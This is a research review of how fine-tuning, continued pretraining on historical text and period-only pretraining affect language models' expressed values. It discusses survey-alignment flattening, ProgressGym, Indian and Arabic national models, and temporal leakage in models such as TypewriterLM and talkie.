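These averages don't directly show whether a model still gives different answers for different people. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) measured this before and after fine-tuning, using 31 WVS questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion, and 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand. Each prompt described a respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The training data came from 20 respondents per country and the test data from 80 others, so the test covered new people but the same questions and countries.

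The researchers trained six small models on data from all 14 countries, and again without the United States and Australia. They measured *alignment* by comparing each answer with the real respondent's, and *diversity* by comparing the model's answers for people from different countries. An answer one place away on an ordered scale earned partial credit. A diversity of 0 means the model gives everyone the same answer.

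Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 points for Gemma 2 to 11.9 for Mistral. Diversity fell in every model too. These are the results of training on all 14 countries:

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Average number of options used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.52 → 5.68 | 2.48 → 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.58 → 9.95 | 2.06 → 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.48 → 3.91 | 2.31 → 1.65 |
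| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.18 → 5.08 | 2.66 → 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.26 → 9.98 | 2.39 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.92 → 5.70 | 2.64 → 1.19 |
| Survey respondents | 37.9 | 3.61 |

Leaving out the two Western countries did not prevent the loss, and Gemma 2's diversity fell to 0.52. After training, most models gave nearly the same answer to a given question regardless of whom the prompt described.

Zhang and colleagues call this anchoring to the majority. On the question about attending religious services, which has seven options, the models mostly moved to the answer that 39% of respondents gave. However, across all cases, the trained models' single answer was the most common one only 46% to 58% of the time. One version of Qwen3 mostly chose an answer about religious services that only 6% of respondents gave. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat",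 but nearly all the trained models said "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest that the models choose a middle option because it is close to many answers. That can't explain the trust result, because "somewhat", which more than half of respondents chose, is also the option with the smallest average distance from everyone's answer.

The losses were uneven. Training on all 14 countries lowered Qwen2.5's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6 for the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning harmed this group across all model families, but their figures support this only for training without the United States and Australia, which lowered all six models' scores. With all 14 countries, three models improved for the group, one barely changed and two got clearly worse.

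The cause of the flattening is less certain than the result. The training data contained individual respondents' answers, which should teach a model the distribution of answers rather than just the most common one. But the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so even a model that had learned the Andorran distribution perfectly would give "somewhat interested" for every Andorran. The answers can therefore lack diversity even when the model's probabilities retain it. A model tested this way also can't reach the human value of 37.9, because that value includes disagreement between people with the same description, and these descriptions predict opinions only weakly.

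This is only part of the explanation, because before fine-tuning the models also gave their most probable answers, and those varied much more with the description. Fine-tuning made the descriptions matter less, but some of the earlier variation may have been noise rather than knowledge of the groups. Repeating the test with the models' full probabilities would show how much real disagreement fine-tuning had removed.

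Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper cause, that training tends to compress information into a few dimensions, dropping the details of smaller groups. As evidence, they report that in most settings fewer than 10% of the artificial neurons most active before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. Training therefore changed a lot inside the models, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show the change caused the flattening.

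### How to keep the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to train on distributions, as Cao and colleagues do, or to penalise a model that gives different groups the same answer, as in ACE-Align. ACE-Align's scores suggest that it keeps at least some of the spread. In the worked example with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that always picks one option can score at most 73 on Luo and colleagues' scale, well below ACE-Align's average of about 85. But Luo and colleagues did not report diversity as Zhang and colleagues define it, so nobody has shown that the method solves that problem.

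Zhang and colleagues tested no remedy, but they suggest *distillation*, in which one model is trained to imitate another's output, to preserve the original model's information about smaller groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele recommend constraints that protect groups outside the target. For instance, a researcher training Bielik on American respondents could add examples for Chinese respondents. This might have exposed the problem early, although a LoRA addition that raises all answers can't satisfy both groups.

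None of these losses accounts for correlations between a person's answers to different questions. Training on each respondent's complete set of answers would, but it needs data on individuals.

### When narrow data changes the whole profile

Bielik's answers about God changed after training on questions unrelated to religion. Betley and colleagues (2025) report a more striking case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. After they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it named the telegraph as an important recent invention.

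Bird names contain no information about the telegraph, so the model must have learned the connection earlier. A plausible explanation is that pretraining text links old names with other features of old writing, and fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to continue as a writer from that time would, whatever the topic. Fine-tuning on old bird names would then be an easy way to steer a model toward a period, but the names would only indicate which period. The values the model expressed would come from its existing picture of the nineteenth century, including what later authors wrote about it. Fine-tuning on period prose, which Underwood and colleagues tried, supplies more of the content.

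Survey fine-tuning may work partly in the same way. If a model trained on Egyptian answers about obedience also moves closer to Egyptians on abortion, it may have learned to answer as an Egyptian, using what it already associated with Egypt. In that case, training on the obedience answers would have had little more effect than naming the country in a prompt. Researchers could check this by training a second model on value-neutral facts about Egypt, such as the names of towns and local birds. If its answers about abortion moved just as far, little of the first model's shift would be due to the values in the survey data.

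The result also means that a narrow training set can have side effects on any topic, including ones nobody considered when writing it. Ordinary instruction data, written to make a model helpful, could shift its values in the same way. Finding such effects requires measuring the model's whole value profile before and after training, because a test limited to bird names would have shown only that the model had learned them.

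## Continued pretraining on historical text

Continued pretraining trains a model on a period's own sermons, statutes and novels. Researchers hope that the model picks up the writers' attitudes along with their style. These texts give it much more to learn from than training on old bird names, which can steer it only toward what it already associates with the nineteenth century.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining language models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They worried that present values might become entrenched, which they called *value lock-in*, and needed models to stand in for past populations so they could test remedies.

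### Eight centuries of text

The corpus contains 38 GB of text dated from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. It comes from four digital collections, and each collection's share depends on how many documents it has and their average length.

| Collection | Documents | Average length in characters | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 68.6% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18.0% |
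| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 10.8% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 2.5% |

More than two thirds of the corpus comes from a legal collection, which also includes letters by the founders of the United States. Early English Books Online starts in 1473, when printing in English began, and mostly contains books from before 1700. The thirteenth-century text therefore came mainly from the Internet Archive and Project Gutenberg. The seventeenth-century text probably came from early printed books, and much of the twentieth-century text probably came from the legal collection. So the kind of writing also varies from century to century.

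Trends in the corpus are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sample passages on five themes, including religion and democracy, and trained a statistical model on the ratings to score the rest. Scores for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But the corpus's early printed books, which include many sermons, also run out at about the time of the fall.

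The dates can be misleading too. One sample, dated 1831, is an abridgment of a book by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, and it quotes Shakespeare. People did read such books in 1831, which is a reason to include it, but it puts writing from earlier centuries under a nineteenth-century date. Another sample, dated 1269, is an allegory about Francis of Assisi in a much later English translation.

Scanned old books are full of errors, so the researchers first ran simple filters, which removed an average of 15% of the characters. They then prompted Mistral-7B, a small language model, to work through the text in short chunks, correcting scanning errors, deleting modern editors' notes, and translating old English and foreign languages into modern English.

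Cleaning the text of a 1491 guide to dying kept its religious content but removed the period's language and introduced a mistake. The cleaned version explains what to do when "one of the lucky ones" dies, where the original probably had "any of likelihood", meaning anyone who is likely to die. It still advises that a friend pray for the sick person and that someone read from the psalms or the life of a saint.

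### Nine centuries, one starting point

The researchers trained Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, separately for each century at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, producing 18 models. Each started from ordinary Llama 3 rather than the previous century's model.

The historical text came to at most 3 GB per century, or very roughly 700 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, some 20,000 times as many.

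Published training logs show how much the models learned from this text. They record the loss on text held back from training, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.28, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.28, or about 10%. The figures below come from *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-70B-C013-pretrain* for the thirteenth century, *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-70B-C016-instruct* for the sixteenth and *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-8B-C018-pretrain* for the eighteenth.

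| Model | Passes through the text | Loss, first measurement → lowest | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th century, 70B | 4 | 0.790 → 0.736 | 45% → 48% |
| 16th century, 70B | 0.5 | 2.386 → 2.275 | 9% → 10% |
| 18th century, 8B | 4 | 2.370 → 2.271 | 9% → 10% |

The first measurement was taken shortly after training began, so the full improvement was slightly larger than the table shows, but still small. Llama 3 could predict most of this text about as well before the training as after it.

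The thirteenth-century text was far easier for Llama 3 to predict than the sixteenth-century text, which is odd because older writing should be harder to predict. The thirteenth-century corpus may contain many near-copies, or well-known works that Llama 3 had already learned. Neither would be a good source of new information about medieval values. The corpus was also smaller, since one pass took about 34 training steps, compared with about 122 for the sixteenth century.

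The researchers then added a short round of instruction tuning so that the models would answer questions. They used GPT-4 to select about 3,000 examples from the Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly datasets. Each example had to be *value-neutral*, meaning that a person with any beliefs could have written it, and *timeless*, meaning that the conversation could have happened at any point in the past thousand years. For the sixteenth-century 70B model, the researchers kept the version from step 10, after at most 1,280 examples, so that it would lose less of the values it had learned from the old text.

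The researchers give one pair of answers, about the relation between God and the King, as an illustration. The thirteenth-century 70B model's answer is that God is the ultimate authority over all creation, including the King. The twenty-first-century model's answer is that the relation depends on the cultural and religious context. The answers differ in the expected direction, but the thirteenth-century model's answer also contains the phrases "is often considered" and "in many monarchies", which sound more like a modern encyclopedia describing medieval belief than like someone who holds it.

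### From 5,104 questions to 19 numbers

To compare the centuries, Qiu and colleagues started with 1,868 questions from three sources: a set of moral dilemmas, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire about worldviews. They reworded some questions and had a language model write new ones on the same themes, which brought the total to 5,104.

The questions cover 19 dimensions. Ten are moral rules, such as not deceiving people, and the test shows which rule a model follows when two conflict. Five are the moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The remaining four are traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated worldviews.

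Each question appears in several wordings. For question x, the researchers compute

m(x) = Σ p(t) × p(a | x, t)

where t is a wording, p(t) its weight and p(a | x, t) the model's probability of choosing answer a, the one that counts toward the dimension. In one dilemma, a student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy. If a model accepts the consequences with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under three equally weighted wordings, it scores 0.7 on that question. The value profile adds up these scores within each dimension.

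GPT-4 removed questions that required knowledge of a particular time, but it kept the one about the graded assignment, which would probably have puzzled most people in 1300. The worldview questions have a similar problem. One asks how to interpret a new discovery about the origin of the universe and offers four answers, including a universe driven by chance and a set of stories that humanity has constructed. A thirteenth-century model can choose the religious answer, but that doesn't show whether it would have framed the question in those terms.

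### What the similarity maps show

The researchers compared every pair of centuries using the cosine similarity of their profiles, which is high for almost any two sets of positive numbers. They drew the results as heat maps, one for each group of dimensions and one for all 19 together.

The models' worldviews mostly become less similar as the distance in time between them grows. A sixteenth-century model, for example, is generally more like a seventeenth-century one than a twentieth-century one. Their moral foundations remain highly similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues conclude that their models have "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values. They later trained a second set of models to improve on this, and included an ordinary Llama 3 chat model in the comparison.

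The worldview result shows that training changed the models in a way related to the date of the text, but not that they changed as people did. The maps compare the models only with one another, so any property of the corpus that shifts gradually from century to century could produce the same pattern.

### Why the centuries look so similar

Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may really have been stable. This is plausible in the abstract, since people in 1300 presumably also thought it wrong to harm the innocent and differed from people today mainly over who counted as innocent. It is less plausible for authority, one of the five foundations. British support for obedience in children fell sharply between 1998 and 2022, and an attitude that can change so much in 24 years is unlikely to have stayed constant for eight centuries.

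The test may also miss differences between the models. The researchers removed questions tied to a particular period, and may have lost those on which the centuries differ most, such as questions about slavery or heresy. Cosine similarity makes the remaining differences look small. If all nine models share a bias from Llama 3, such as a preference for one answer position, their profiles will look alike whatever they learned. Averaging over several wordings reduces this problem but may not remove it.

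Modern pretraining is another likely cause. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models already distinguish all five moral foundations internally after pretraining, and that later training changes these distinctions only selectively. This is indirect evidence, since a model can tell loyalty from purity without favouring either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the answers of an open model, OLMo-2-32B, to matching documents in its training data. For English answers to moral questions, 96.4% of these documents came from pretraining. But pretraining supplied by far the most text, so it would account for most matches even if later stages had more influence per document.

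*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) cites evidence from historical linguistics that leakage from modern pretraining causes problems for models fine-tuned on old text. However, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that acquired compassion for animals through extra training between pretraining and instruction tuning, and calls this a viable way to instil lasting values. Text chosen to promote one value is probably a much stronger signal than a random sample of a century's writing, in which authors disagree and mostly write about other things.

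The amount of training therefore matters, and here it was small. The sixteenth-century 70B model was trained on only half of its text. The eighteenth-century 8B model went through its text four times, but its loss on held-out text stopped improving before the end of the first pass. Its loss on the training text kept falling, from about 2.25 to 2.03, which suggests that it was memorising passages and that more training on the same text would not have helped.

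The loss may have flattened because training had almost stopped, rather than because the model had learned all it could from the eighteenth century. The size of each training step depends on a setting called the *learning rate*. In Qiu and colleagues' usual settings, it shrinks with (1 − s)¹¹, where s is the share of training already completed. After one of four passes, it is down to 0.75¹¹, or 4% of its peak. If this model used the same schedule, each step was by then too small to change the model much.

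Modernising the text could have strengthened or weakened the effect of the training. Old spelling and phrasing help a model recognise the period and draw on what it associates with that period, as the experiment with bird names suggests, and Mistral-7B removed those cues. On the other hand, a model that learns old attitudes only in old spelling may not express them when someone asks a question in modern English. Mistral-7B may also have softened some of the views it was supposed to translate faithfully.

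The changing mix of sources is a poor explanation for the similarity, because a model trained mostly on sermons and one trained mostly on legal texts should differ more than the gap between their dates would account for. But the mix could explain the worldview trend. If legal texts gradually replace religious books in the training data, models of centuries far apart will differ in how religious they sound, even if the population's beliefs never changed.

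Too little training and an insensitive test seem the most likely reasons the models showed no clear difference on moral foundations. Their predictions improved little according to the training logs, and filtering for timeless questions made a difference less likely to appear. The effect of modernising the text is harder to judge, because nobody has published a comparison with models trained on the same text in its original wording.

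### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by training a small model on each of two well-documented periods, such as 1600–1650 and 1850–1900. They would need a baseline for how much models differ by chance, which they could get by mixing the text of both periods, splitting it at random into two halves and training a model on each half. If the period models differ no more than the baseline models do, the training has not captured any difference between the periods.

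| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt test | Train a model on text that openly argues for strict obedience, then give it the same questions | Its scores barely change |
| Too little training | Use 1, 3, 10 and 30 GB of text per period | The two periods' scores move further apart as the amount grows |
| Modern pretraining | Train new models from scratch on the same text | The new models differ between periods, but the Llama models don't |
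| Modernised text | Keep the original wording | The difference between periods grows |
| Changing sources | Use the same kinds of writing, in the same shares, for both periods | The difference in worldview shrinks |
| Real stability | Have historians rate the moral claims in passages from both periods | The ratings are also similar |

The obedience test should come first, because the other results mean little if the questions can't detect a value that researchers deliberately put in the model. It also takes few resources. The experiment with original wording needs questions in both modern and period English, to check whether a model expresses the old attitudes only in the old language.

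The comparison with a model trained from scratch is the hardest to interpret, because a model that has learned only from a few gigabytes of old text will be much worse at answering questions, and its confused answers could be mistaken for unusual values. A fairer test would be to train two models from scratch, one on old text and one on modern text of the same kinds and amount, and compare the difference between them with the difference between two Llama models trained further on the same two sets of text.

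The historians' ratings also have limits. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* notes that even experts find it relatively difficult to judge whether a passage suits a given period. Rating how strongly a passage defends obedience may be easier, but such ratings can miss values that writers took for granted and so did not defend.

### The tasks for which the models were built

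Qiu and colleagues use the models in three benchmark tasks, in which an AI system goes through the centuries in order and has to learn from each century's model. Studying history was not their main reason for building the models.

In PG-Follow, the system receives the answer preferences of the current century's model and must match that model's values. In PG-Predict, it receives the same preferences but scores higher if its values resemble those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences the simulated population. The researchers fine-tune the population on both the next century's answers and the AI system's answers, then check whether the population still changes as the original sequence did. A system that entrenches old values should slow that change.

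The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Other methods extrapolate the recent trend in those preferences. For example, one century's model might prefer answer B (scored −1) and the next century's model answer A (scored +1). A straight line through these scores gives +3 for the following century, so the training data includes the preference for A three times.

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the best scores from following the current century were higher than the best from extending the trend on both PG-Follow (7.03 vs. 6.95 out of 8) and PG-Predict (31.7 vs. 31.3 out of 45). On PG-Coevolve, a more complex extrapolation scored higher than following the current century (39.0 vs. 36.7 out of 45). Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

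PG-Follow scores are sums of cosine similarities between models that were quite similar to begin with. A system that never changed its values might also score well, but the published results don't include such a system for comparison. Until the models of different centuries differ more, a high score is weak evidence that a method can track moral change.

### National and regional text

ProgressGym has had few successors. It is very hard to find published studies from 2025 and 2026 that continue pretraining a model on historical text and measure its values before and after. Continued pretraining on national or regional text is common, but developers usually do it to improve a model's language skills, and they test for those skills. AMD's *Continued Pretraining*, a guide based on the Finnish model Poro 2, mainly reports that the model's Finnish is substantially better than Llama 3.1's and that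 its English stayed solid.

The Arabic model AceGPT comes closer to a test of values. Its developers trained Llama 2 further on Arabic text. In the comparison by AlKhamissi and colleagues, AceGPT's answers matched those of Egyptian respondents better than Llama 2's did when the prompts were in Arabic, but slightly worse when they were in English. The Arabic text may therefore have changed mainly how the model answers in Arabic. But AceGPT also had Arabic instruction tuning and preference training designed to suit local values, so the gain could have come from those.

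*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for India and six general ones. With an ordinary English prompt, all six Indian models were further from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was. Sarvam-M, the most accurate of the six, was further from India than Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from.

The researchers also used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans disagree. They measured which population a model resembled more:

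nCAD = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)]

Sim is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between two answer distributions. Dividing by the difference between the countries puts questions on the same scale, from −1 for fully American to +1 for fully Indian. Sarvam-M averaged about −0.22, closer to the American end than Mistral 3.1. None of the models that could be tested this way leaned significantly toward India.

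One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% said "very good" and 17% said "very bad", while 63% of Americans said "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. To match the Indian distribution, it would have to move about 81% of its probability to other answers, compared with 35% to match the American one. Many developers would not want a chatbot to recommend military rule to 30% of its users, so a poor match on this question is not necessarily a defect. But the mismatch shows that training for India had not made the model's answers resemble Indian opinion.

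Knowledge of Indian customs didn't improve much either. Agarwal and colleagues compared four of the Indian models with the general models they were built on. On multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, Aryabhatta improved from 50% to 53%, while the other three got worse. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M's accuracy fell from 61% to 35% on questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether it is acceptable to pass the salt with the left hand.

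These results provide little evidence about continued pretraining itself. Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data, because almost every Indian model relied on instruction examples that were translated from English or very few in number. Translated examples teach a model to write Hindi but keep the original author's assumptions. Nanda, another of the six, is a better example of continued pretraining, because its developers trained Llama 3 further on Hindi text before instruction tuning. It also leaned toward American opinion, but the researchers didn't test the version of Llama it started from, so nobody can tell from their data whether the Hindi text moved it closer to Indian opinion.

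That comparison would be easy to make because the weights of several such models can be downloaded from both before and after the additional pretraining. Researchers could give the two versions of Poro 2, without any instruction tuning, the same survey questions in Finnish and English. They could then compare the answers with those of Finnish respondents, whereas no survey data exist for the thirteenth century.

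## Pretraining from scratch on period text

ProgressGym's models all started from Llama 3, which Meta had trained on mostly modern text. To build a period-trained model, developers instead start with random weights and train only on text written before a cutoff date.

The main reason to do this is that a modern model can't forget. Suppose a model playing a diplomat of 1913 predicts a European war. It may have inferred this from the politics of the time, or it may be repeating what it learned about 1914. Researchers call this problem *lookahead bias*, and instructions don't reliably remove it. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had modern models write as if in 1914, up to 20% of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that x", according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*

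Hindsight can affect values too, where it is harder to spot. A modern model playing an opponent of women's suffrage has learned that the campaign succeeded, so its character may sound aware of being on the losing side. A model trained only on text from before women won the vote doesn't have this knowledge, but it has to learn everything, including grammar and arithmetic, from whatever old text has survived.

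### From library scans to a model

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff just before the First World War.

They first needed text with known dates. Their corpus has 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, most of them from the nineteenth century. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of it and books from the British Library another 1.7%. The rest includes parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

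The Harvard books lean toward American publications, and the 1913 cutoff sets only the latest date. TypewriterLM therefore represents two centuries of British and American print rather than England in 1913. Its definitions reflect this mixture. When asked what a train is, one version of the model described passenger cars behind a locomotive, but it described a coach as a horse-drawn vehicle and defined "matches" only as the act of matching.

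All of this text came from paper, and the programs that convert scans into text make mistakes. Luo and colleagues kept only the Harvard books and British Library pages with high recognition scores, dropped very short paragraphs from the Harvard books, and rejoined words that the programs had split at column edges. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on raw scanned text learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems transcribe scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are developing their own transcription system. ProgressGym's use of Mistral-7B to correct old text carried a similar risk.

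Cleaning can't repair all scanned text. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and tried to correct twenty short passages by hand. In eleven of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair because the scanning program had made errors such as alternating lines from two neighbouring columns. Such text can still teach a model period vocabulary, but little about how writers argued for their opinions.

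The next step is to remove what later people added. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, donors' names, catalogue numbers, editors' credits and web addresses. Any that remain can end up in a model's output, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still outputs "Digitized by Google". Modern introductions and footnotes are a bigger problem for values, because editors often use them to tell readers what to think of the old text.

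The developers also need a *tokenizer*, which splits text into the pieces that the model processes. Luo and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in the corpus. It might join "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". They stopped at 32,000 pieces. A tokenizer built from modern text would have included pieces for modern words. Kocur's Polish tokenizer needs 1.93 times as many pieces as a modern Polish one for a set of terms from after 1918, but only 1.16 times as many for period terms. A period tokenizer can't keep modern knowledge out by itself, because smaller pieces can still be combined into any modern word.

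A common rule of thumb is that a model makes the best use of computing power when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For TypewriterLM that would be 145 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as the corpus contains. Luo and colleagues therefore went through the corpus 2.59 times, for a total of about 140 billion. Repetition helps, but in Kocur's experiments it helped less than using a larger model. A second pass over the text lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.12, while a model two to three times as large lowered it by 0.20 to 0.23.

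The resulting model is weak. TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text with about a fifth as many parameters, answered 50.8%, and the much newer Qwen3-4B answered 77.4%. Part of the gap comes from the modern wording of tests. In another test, models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. When Luo and colleagues had some of the scenes rewritten in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A values questionnaire in present-day English probably puts a period model at a similar disadvantage.

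### talkie, its modern twin and other models

| Model | Parameters | Text | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7 |
| talkie | 13 billion | English, up to 1930 | 260 billion | 20 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | 20 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.77 billion | Books, 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion | 34 |
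| Wieszcz-XIX, largest | 0.35 billion | Polish, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion | 19 |

Small models like the last two are cheap to train. Kocur trained three Polish models for about $104, and GPT-1914 would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

The cutoff for talkie is the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States. Its corpus is more varied than TypewriterLM's and includes newspapers, periodicals, patents and court decisions as well as books. Talkie also has a *modern twin*, a model with the same architecture trained on web text with the same amount of computing.

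On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap.

The twin could be very useful for studying values, because a difference between its answers and talkie's couldn't come from the models' size or design. The difference could still come from the kinds of writing they were trained on, since patents and web pages differ in more than date.

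Luo and colleagues describe Ranke-4B, a family of models that a team of economic historians trained with different training-data cutoffs. Researchers could ask the models with 1913 and 1946 cutoffs the same questions to see how the answers change across two world wars.

### Testing the cutoff

To check whether a model's knowledge really ends at its cutoff, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable each model found the descriptions:

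bits per byte = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here p(text) is the probability the model gives the whole description. Dividing by the number of bytes makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is about 37 bits, which makes the later description more than a hundred billion times less probable. The rise is unlikely to come from the descriptions themselves, because a modern Llama model's scores stayed fairly flat over the same centuries.

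A second test checked whether models could recall the events. Luo and colleagues took 1,744 events that a modern Gemini model knew and asked each period model what had happened and in which year. To pass under the strict criterion, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The better of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions passed for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones (a single event). The conversational version of talkie passed for 34.5% of earlier events and 0.0% of later ones. When the year didn't count, the pass rate on later events rose to 0.6% for TypewriterLM and 0.9% for talkie.

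These leakage rates may understate how much information from after the cutoff is in the corpus. TypewriterLM failed to recall almost 94% of the events before its cutoff, although its corpus presumably describes many of them, so it may also fail to recall most of the later events that leaked in.

Kocur's test used words instead of events. He put period terms and terms from after 1918 into period-style sentences and compared the largest Polish model with Bielik, the modern Polish model.

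| | Period terms, bits per byte | Terms from after 1918, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik | 1.39 | 1.26 |

The period model did better than Bielik on the old terms and much worse on the new ones. An overall difference in quality would not produce this pattern. Kocur had used some of the new terms to filter the corpus, so he repeated the test with other new terms, such as "penicillin" and "helicopter". The score was almost the same, at 4.00.

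A period model's output may not reveal gaps in its knowledge. Given the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the Polish model dated it to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It also had Poland join the European Union in 1669, as if this were a union of two dynasties. A modern survey question could go wrong in the same way, with the model fluently answering a different question from the one asked.

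### How later text gets in

*Temporal leakage* often starts with a wrong date in a catalogue. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to serial publications. Libraries may date these by the series' first year, so later volumes passed the filter. For example, *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, but one volume in the corpus describes the founding of Czechoslovakia. The volume dates the founding to October 18, 1918, and TypewriterLM gave the same year but a different day, November 27. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789.

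Leakage also affected talkie. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They also report that the larger model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter that removed documents containing word sequences typical of later times.

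Kocur searched the Polish corpus for leaks of later text before training. Such searches produce many false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error in an encyclopedia turned 1289 into 1989. The final audit removed 2.47% of the text, including some duplicates. The number of documents that mention Hitler fell from 331 to zero.

Even so, Kocur estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the remaining text is from after 1918. Some of this is later translations that the library had filed under the period of the original work, including volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. A search for modern words or dates would not catch such a book.

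Leaked attitudes are even harder to find than leaked facts. A model that names the president of 1936 has clearly learned something from after 1930, but a tolerant remark about divorce could come from 1910 or 1950. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect later social values. If later text makes up less than 1% of a corpus, it probably has little effect on the model's attitude to obedience, which nineteenth-century authors wrote about constantly. But the later text could supply much of what the model learned about subjects they seldom discussed in print, such as homosexuality.

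### Prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining compared

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tried all three methods on one target, books published from 1905 to 1914. They had each model continue passages from these books. A small model trained to date American texts then estimated a date for each continuation. The researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of these estimates with the distribution for the real books.

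| Model | Method | Divergence from the real books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt with one passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt with 20 passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | Pretraining on period books | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages | 0.002 |

The prompt gave GPT-4o the date of the book, but its continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose. For instance, it continued a 1913 passage about photography by discussing the difficulties of photographing wildlife. Fine-tuning and period pretraining both fixed this problem almost completely.

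However, this is a test of style. The dating model can rely on words and phrases, regardless of whether a statement is true or anyone at the time would have agreed with it. GPT-1914's continuation of the photography passage sounds right, but it advises that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

The researchers therefore also tested content, using 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that doctors of the time often blamed on a fungus. Others described distant countries with the racial generalisations common at the time. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the question-passage pairs at a time and kept the rest for testing.

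Three experts first judged answers one by one. They rated 48% of the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

In a second test, other experts saw four answers to the same question and had to find the authentic one.

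| Source of the answer | Share of times experts picked it |
|---|---|
| Authentic passage | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
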